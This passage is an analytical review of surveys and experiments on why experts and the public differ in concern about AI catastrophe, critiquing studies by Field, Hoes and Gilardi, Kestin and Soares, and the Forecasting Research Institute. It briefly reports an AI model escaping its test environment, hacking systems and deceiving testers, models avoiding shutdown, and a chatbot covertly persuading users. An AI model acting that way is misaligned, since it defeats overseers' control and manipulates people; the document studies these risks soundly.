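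However, a handful of safety researchers may have produced much of this pattern. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, and safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks because that is their job. Field reports their average agreement with nine statements, and every average is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for instance, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven people answered.

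The seven safety researchers in Field's small sample could account for most of the correlation of −0.23 that Field found between knowing the concept of instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field reports that the safety researchers' average agreement with that statement was 1.57, while the others averaged about 3.3. Suppose the seven also averaged 3.5 on the five-point scale for knowing the concept, which runs from 0 to 4, and 80 other people averaged 1.1. With a typical spread of answers, the whole sample would then show a correlation of about −0.20 even if knowledge and agreement were unrelated among the 80.

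The same problem affects the result about switching AI off. About 20 to 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% who agreed with the statement were three or four people. If all seven safety researchers were in this group and none agreed, 20–25% of the others did. That is still well below 41%, but with fewer than 20 people left, the difference could easily be due to chance. Field gives no separate correlations for academics and engineers, which would show whether the pattern holds without the safety researchers.

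Field's abstract also understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but that is the share who knew the concept fairly well or very well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant. Experts could also have met the idea without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the concept predicts.

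Field concludes that experts fall into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first group tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. These opinions go together, but they are all opinions about AI. Someone who thinks we can always turn an AI off has already dismissed one of the main reasons to fear it, so we would expect them to think the danger is exaggerated. An explanation based on worldview would have to start from beliefs people held before they thought about AI risk, such as how fast the world changes or how far to trust thought experiments. Field compares the two groups to Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers but didn't ask about these earlier beliefs.

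Field also gave people one of four passages to read, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. That conclusion is too strong because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and with groups that small, only a large effect would show up.

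### Expectations about the future

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% figure is small partly because of how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete for this reason. They also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. This is still a minority, and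 some of the people in it were probably not thinking of a catastrophe.

This result is compatible with the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey, because naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. The two surveys also agree about which harms researchers worry about most. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario.

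The teams also disagree about each other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures come from the same data. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the final analysis used 4,260 responses (4.3%). The 15% rate for Grace and colleagues counts everyone who answered at least one question, nearly all of whom finished, so their rate is higher by either measure.

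O'Donovan and colleagues' most useful finding for explaining concern is that it varies with whether researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that it is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI seems to make people both more hopeful and more afraid.

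The link makes sense, since people have little reason to fear a machine they think nobody will build. But it doesn't explain why researchers' expectations differ. Technical evidence could be part of the reason. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could agree and still think AGI is inevitable by some other route, but that is a judgement more about the long-run course of science than about any particular model.

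### Religion and politics among researchers

There is very little evidence on whether researchers' religion or politics affects their concern about AI. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw the risks and benefits of AI. The largest difference was in the share who saw both high risks and high benefits, which was 41% of scientists and 21% of the public. They also tested whether these views were linked to political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the study, don't report what it found about ideology.

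No published survey appears to show whether religious or conservative AI researchers give a higher or lower probability of catastrophe than their colleagues. Grace and colleagues could easily fill this gap by adding two questions to their next survey. Because religious and secular researchers have similar technical training, a difference between them would be hard to explain by one group knowing less about AI.

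### Skill, familiarity or outlook?

Among people who already work in AI, technical skill is the weakest predictor of concern. Researchers' estimates barely vary with their citations or type of employer, and those with long experience tend to be slightly less concerned. This conclusion is fairly firm for researchers because it comes from thousands of answers, but it doesn't show how expertise would matter in a comparison that included people with none.

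Familiarity with the arguments is a better predictor of concern, but still a weak one. Field's correlation of −0.23 is small, and a few safety researchers may explain most of it. In Grace and colleagues' much larger sample, the probable gap between 41% and 34% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, which explains about 0.5% of the variation. Both studies suggest that people who know more of the arguments are more concerned, which gives some support to the familiarity argument, but neither can show whether the arguments caused the concern.

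The effect of outlook is the hardest to judge. Researchers who expect AGI are five times as likely as others to name existential risk as their greatest worry, but only 5% of them do, so the expectation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in who gives that answer. Asking researchers to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe would be a fairer test, because even those most worried about one may name a more immediate concern. Expecting AGI is also partly a technical forecast and partly a premise of the argument for existential risk, so even a strong link would not show that general outlook drives concern.

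Researchers' broader expectations about how fast technology changes may still explain more of their disagreement than either skill or familiarity does. Koçak and colleagues' finding that informed people mostly dispute forecasts and causal claims is some evidence for this. But nobody has yet measured those expectations separately from beliefs about AI, so this conclusion is much less secure than the one about technical skill.

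## What happens when people are shown the arguments

Surveys cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people seek out the arguments. An experiment can, if researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Field tried this on AI experts and found no significant change, but had only about 22 readers for each passage. Researchers have run much larger experiments on the public and usually found a small change.

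### Headlines and single arguments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with their opening lines, or to read nothing. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's covered present harms such as bias, and a third's covered benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in style.

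People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than people who read nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. The 0.31 difference could be chance once we allow for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would look significant by luck even if all were false.

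Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone can believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think it never will, so the rise of about a quarter of a point does not show that anyone's probability estimate rose. To address this, Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions after the first experiment about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

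The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They showed no consistent sign of this. In the first, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop.

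People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as much more worried about present risks. But the main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry, and people rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The questions also covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should give it a low rating.

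AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a smaller poll that did ask for probability estimates. In each of four rounds, people estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave the estimate again. In the main round, with about 500 people, the average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points from 24%, with 20% of people raising their estimates and 15% lowering them. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven (roughly 100 people to 75) would occur about 6% of the time.

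One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, just the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling. It raised estimates less than most of the others, but two real arguments did worse. The argument from expert opinion, that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, did worst. A reader of the post suggested that this figure pulled people's estimates down towards it. Someone who started at 24% could also quite reasonably have lowered their estimate on hearing that experts say 5%.

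In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first round had only 40 people, and the rounds were separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups. Still, the effect of "exposure to the arguments" may depend on whether people also see counterarguments. A news story usually gives one side of the case for AI risk and a debate gives both, so the two could move the same person in opposite directions.

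### An audience that chose to come

Probability estimates shifted more at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

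People chose from seven ranges, and in the middle of the scale one step counts as 20 points. So the average rise of about six points came from a third of the audience moving up by large steps, while 61% did not move at all. The amount of movement depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
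|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what the familiarity argument predicts, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who have just changed their minds may well decide that they knew little before, which would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

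There was also no comparison group, such as similar people who heard an unrelated talk, and some people change their answers just because they are asked twice.

Even if the event caused the whole rise, the result would be very little evidence about people who weren't there. The book was titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who found that ridiculous could easily stay away. Suppose a talk would raise the estimates of the 2% of a city's adults who are open to the argument by 10 points and leave the other 98% unmoved. If only the 2% attend, the survey will show a rise of 10 points, but giving the talk to every adult in the city would raise the average by 0.2 points.

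Self-selection may also explain why, before the talk, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave no higher estimates than people who had read a little. If reading the arguments causes concern, we might expect a difference. But perhaps the only newcomers who came were already frightened, which would make this audience a poor sample for detecting one.

### Persuading people and mobilising them

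In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages about AI risk most likely to get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

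Messages about jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern catastrophic harm, did better than those about existential risk and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

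Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. The experiment did not test any of these explanations, and the wording of the messages could also be responsible. A single badly received message lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and the existential theme also had only three messages.

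Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose between messages and had no group that saw none, so their test can rank the messages but can't show how much any of them achieved. One message would come first even if all of them were useless, and an effective message could come last. For example, a message that would raise the share of people willing to sign a petition by 7 points would tend to lose to messages that would raise it by 9, 10 and 12 points.

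They also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A person might become convinced that AI could cause extinction and still choose the message about jobs, because they know someone who has lost a job or because they don't see what a petition would do about extinction. This would fit The Argument's poll, in which most voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues.

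In a much larger experiment, persuasion and mobilisation did not go together. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to read either no statement or an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and no version was about catastrophe.

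| Statement | Change in share who want politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The balanced statement convinced some people that politicians should act, but it made people less willing to sign any of the petitions. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

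### Do different people respond differently?

If concern follows knowledge, people new to the arguments should change their views most. If it follows worldview, the same text should affect people differently depending on their values. Battiston and colleagues tested for such differences and found no significant ones by political ideology, country, general risk aversion or lack of knowledge about AI.

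People's prior beliefs affected their responses in the opposite direction to polarisation. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were optimistic. People don't seem to have simply accepted whatever suited their side, though part of the pattern may arise because someone who already mentions job losses can't be persuaded to start mentioning them.

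Reading a statement did make the choice of petitions more polarised among people over 65 and among those with negative feelings about technology. Those feelings are similar to the techno-skepticism that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured. Battiston and colleagues also recorded the cultural values that Kahan uses, but they do not list them among the traits that made no difference.

These results are less decisive than the sample size suggests. The knowledge question was about how large language models work, and only 24% of the group that read no statement got it right. Someone could answer it correctly without having heard of instrumental convergence, so it does not test familiarity with the arguments for catastrophe.

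Differences between groups are also much harder to detect than overall effects. With 800 participants, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in 2026, is expected to detect an overall effect as small as about 0.24 standard deviations, but a difference between political groups only if it is at least about 0.49. Detecting a group difference of 0.24 would take about four times as many participants, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

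The same applies to Battiston and colleagues. If we split their sample into two equal political halves, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 5 percentage points. If the pessimistic statement had moved one side by 9 points and the other by 4, the study would probably have missed the difference. It rules out a strong response on one side combined with a sharp move in the opposite direction on the other, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference.

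The only test that compared liberals and conservatives on catastrophe used focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, of people reacting to a script about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

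On this evidence, people's politics affected how far they trusted a warning, while a concrete event persuaded people on both sides. That would support both explanations, since values would decide which sources people believe and new facts would still change minds. But Engagious gives no figures for the effect. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and the second script differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. The scripts weren't randomly assigned, so we can't be sure that the incident made the difference.

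Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect similar responses across groups. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI system uses evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor for religiosity was 0.10, so the data were about ten times as likely if religiosity made no difference to the effect as if it did. The factor for party was 0.19, so the data were about five times as likely if party made no difference. Believing in a conspiracy is different from estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, but if religion and party generally determined how people weigh evidence, we would expect them to make a difference in these conversations too.

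### Small shifts and large gaps

The shifts and the gaps between groups come from different questions, so they are only roughly comparable. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults (2026) found a very small gap between political groups, with 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents seeing AI as a risk to society.

| Comparison | What people answered about | Size |
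|---|---|---|
| Five catastrophe headlines or none, Hoes and Gilardi | AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Women and men, Travis M. | Average concern about 16 issues, 0 to 4 | 0.25 |
| Before and after one argument, AI Impacts | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 1.3 percentage points |
| Before and after the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 6.4 points |
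| Worried participants and sceptics in 2023, Forecasting Research Institute | Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25 points, between medians |
| Pessimistic statement or none, Battiston and colleagues | Whether politicians should intervene | 6.7 points |
| Republicans and independents, University of Wisconsin–Madison | Whether AI is a risk to society | 2.6 points |
| Liberals and conservatives in 2026, YouGov | Concern about AI ending humanity | 17 points |

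Five headlines shifted people's views by about as much as women and men differ, and a short political statement shifted them by more than the parties differ on general risk. Reading one argument barely changed the gap between informed sceptics and informed worriers.

Percentage points can be misleading because the size of a shift depends on where people start, as it did for Nadia and Owen. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If the Harvard talk had the same effect on the odds of someone who started at 5%, that person would move to about 6.4%, and the median sceptic in the 2023 project would move from 0.10% to 0.13%. The same argument produces its largest shift in percentage points when the audience starts near 50%. The worried participants' odds were over 300 times the sceptics', so it would take more than twenty independent pieces of evidence as strong as the talk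 to raise a sceptic's estimate to theirs.

A small shift in a randomised experiment is good evidence that arguments cause some concern, and that people who read about AI risk aren't more worried only because worried people choose to read about it. It is much weaker evidence about how much past reading explains today's differences, because the experiments measure the effect of one more exposure on people who have already seen years of films and news stories about AI. If half the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already knew the arguments and were unaffected by seeing them again, the average effect of 0.25 points would mean an effect of about 0.5 points on the other half.

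A stronger form of persuasion might also change opinions about AI much more than five headlines did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

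How long the effects last may matter more than how large they are. Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same session as the reading or the talk. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no difference between the groups. With around 750 people in each group, the follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but would usually have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

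Suppose someone reads one argument a month and each raises their estimate by 1.3 points. If none of the increase fades, their estimate will be 31 points higher after two years, which is more than the gap between the median sceptic and the median worried participant. If half of the accumulated increase fades every month, their estimate will never be more than 2.6 points above where it started.

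## What happens when forecasters debate and AI progress arrives

Most of the persuasion experiments took minutes, and participants had little reason to think hard about their answers. Specialists and skilled forecasters who argue for weeks or months might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute organised two such debates, in 2022 and 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so we can check some of the forecasts and ask whether events have changed minds that arguments did not.

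### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or threats to humanity in general. They discussed their forecasts in teams over four stages. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

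The figures below are median estimates of the chance of each outcome by 2100. A catastrophe again means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
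| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were almost the same. AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war was about seven times theirs. So part of the disagreement over AI seems to be a general disagreement about how easily humanity could die out. Another part is specific to AI, since the groups differed much more over a catastrophe from AI than over a catastrophe from any cause.

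Individual answers support the same conclusion, since people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowing more about AI would not explain why someone also worries about nuclear weapons. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, suggests that people may differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is. That would be a difference in epistemic worldview in the sense used here.

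The correlation has other possible explanations. Some people may write 0.001% for anything they find far-fetched, while others write 1%. The risks also overlap, because AI could help someone engineer a disease. In addition, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement often read about these dangers together, so they may have learned to worry about them as a set.

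The experts who finished the tournament may also have been unusual. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project would be more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas such as extinction from AI. Nobody tested this, but it is a good reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

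### Why so few people moved

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. One waited more than a week for comments on a forecast and had forgotten the details by the time they arrived. The same person never felt connected to their team, whose dozen or so members were mostly anonymous usernames.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As this explanation predicts, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

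The difference between short and long forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the experts and superforecasters agreed where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. We would expect the same pattern from reasonable people with different priors, since they share plenty of evidence about the next two years and hardly any about 2100. The mistaken guesses about other people's forecasts are harder to explain with priors alone, and suggest that worried participants overestimated how widely their view was shared.

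### Eight weeks of closer argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 project, which was partly a response to complaints about the tournament. The 11 sceptics were tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

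The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and other organisations. Both sides argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

By the end, the worried participants' median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the debate probably caused only a little of this. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said that policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, the OpenAI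 model that came out just before the project. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover without extinction more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Part of the gap could have come from the project's strict definition of an existential catastrophe, so participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% among worried participants and 1% among sceptics. The sceptics thought mass death more likely than extinction, but the worried group's median was still 32 times theirs.

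Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about how the world works in general.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing every human would be very hard, and that thought experiments are a poor basis for a forecast. The worried participants named much the same points when they summarised the case for low risk. The sceptics also correctly reported that the worried participants pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

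The sceptics knew about instrumental convergence and could explain it, yet their median estimate barely changed. This counts against the familiarity argument, at least for these people. Karger says there is no sign that another thousand hours would have produced agreement.

However, the sceptics had all spent months in the 2022 tournament and finished with estimates below 1%, so anyone the arguments had persuaded would not have qualified. This is the reverse of the filtering that Trammell described, because the Institute chose people who had stayed unconvinced. The project therefore shows that people can know the arguments well and reject them, but it provides very little evidence about how a typical newcomer would react.

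The evidence that the two sides understood each other also has gaps. The researchers themselves judged that the two sets of summaries matched, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Listing an argument is easier than seeing why others find it convincing.

### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, some event by 2030 should bring them together. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers might do this, and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, participants said how likely a yes was, and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe.

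Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would be reassuring and lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. As with Dorst's sceptic, a change of mind that the person can predict should already have happened, so these numbers have to average out to the current estimate:

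0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This is why the likely answer changes people's forecasts so little. A yes would cut this person's odds to a fifth, while a no would raise them by only about a quarter.

We can judge how informative the question is by comparing it with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe, which would move the person's estimate to 100% or 0%. The usual method is to square each possible change in the estimate and average the squares, weighted by their chances. This gives 0.2 × 18.8² + 0.8 × 4.7², or about 88, for the question and 0.25 × 75² + 0.75 × 25², or 1,875, for the oracle. The question is therefore about 5% as informative as the oracle. By the researchers' own measure, at least half of the participants on each side had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle.

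A question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

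It may seem strange that such an alarming discovery would settle so little. The sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, according to Karger, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. Suppose that a worried participant at 25% gives it a 30% chance, and would go to 30% after a yes and to about 22.9% after a no. (The worried participant's numbers are invented, because they make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

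| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| If testers find the abilities | 30% | 1% | 29.0 |
| If they do not | 22.9% | 0.09% | 22.8 |

The discovery would widen the gap in percentage points, as the shutdown test did for Nadia and Owen. Without the discovery, the gap would narrow by about two points. The expected gap is 22.8 points if we use the sceptic's 1% forecast of the discovery, and 24.6 if we use the worried participant's 30%. Either way, most of the original gap is still there in 2030.

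The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So nearly all the narrowing that anyone can expect by 2030 has to come from the worried side becoming less worried.

The two sides also wanted to know different things. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about AI alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Neither side cared much about AI's economic effects over the next few years or about most measures of its abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people might interpret the same answer differently. On hearing that an AI "resisted being shut down", a worried person may picture it holding off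 a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that only technically met the wording of the question.

One of the most informative questions for each side was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, which would be sensible. But people who simply wanted to agree with their peers would respond the same way, and the project could not tell the two explanations apart.

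The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. An OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, which Engagious used in its focus groups in 2026, might count as such a demonstration. There appears to be no published follow-up asking the same 22 people about it.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Participants estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or leave people with very low wellbeing. The median was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics.

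They also agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outdo humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried participants expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

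The sceptics seem to have a different timetable from the worried, and may be less confident that all will be well than their 0.12% estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 suggests. If their 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than twenty times that estimate. So either they expected most of the danger to come after 2100, or most of their 30% was for outcomes that fall short of an existential catastrophe.

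The question changed both the period and the list of harms, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each change. Participants also estimated each harm separately, and people's separate estimates often add up to more than their estimate of the whole. And a thousand years is so long that the estimates of 30% and 40% may both reflect not knowing. Still, the agreement suggests that the sceptics did not think advanced AI was harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

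When people expect the danger matters for what they should do as well as for what they believe. It is reasonable for someone who expects it around 2400 to leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more, but not for someone who expects it by 2045.

### A disagreement about the world in general

Karger concluded that misunderstanding and different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap, and found significant evidence for the other two explanations. One of these is a general difference in outlook, and the evidence for it is mostly what participants wrote about how fast the world changes and how much to trust long arguments.

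These statements were made in a debate about AI, so they may partly result from the disagreement itself. A person who already doubts that AI is dangerous has a good reason to say that long arguments are unreliable. The correlation between forecasts of different risks in the 2022 tournament is better evidence, since it draws on subjects other than AI. It would be even better to ask both sides about unrelated changes, such as how fast a new energy technology will spread, and see whether the sceptics expect less change there too. The tournament included some questions of this kind, and their answers are now known.

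### Who foresaw what

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that everyone had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI's actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students.

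| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

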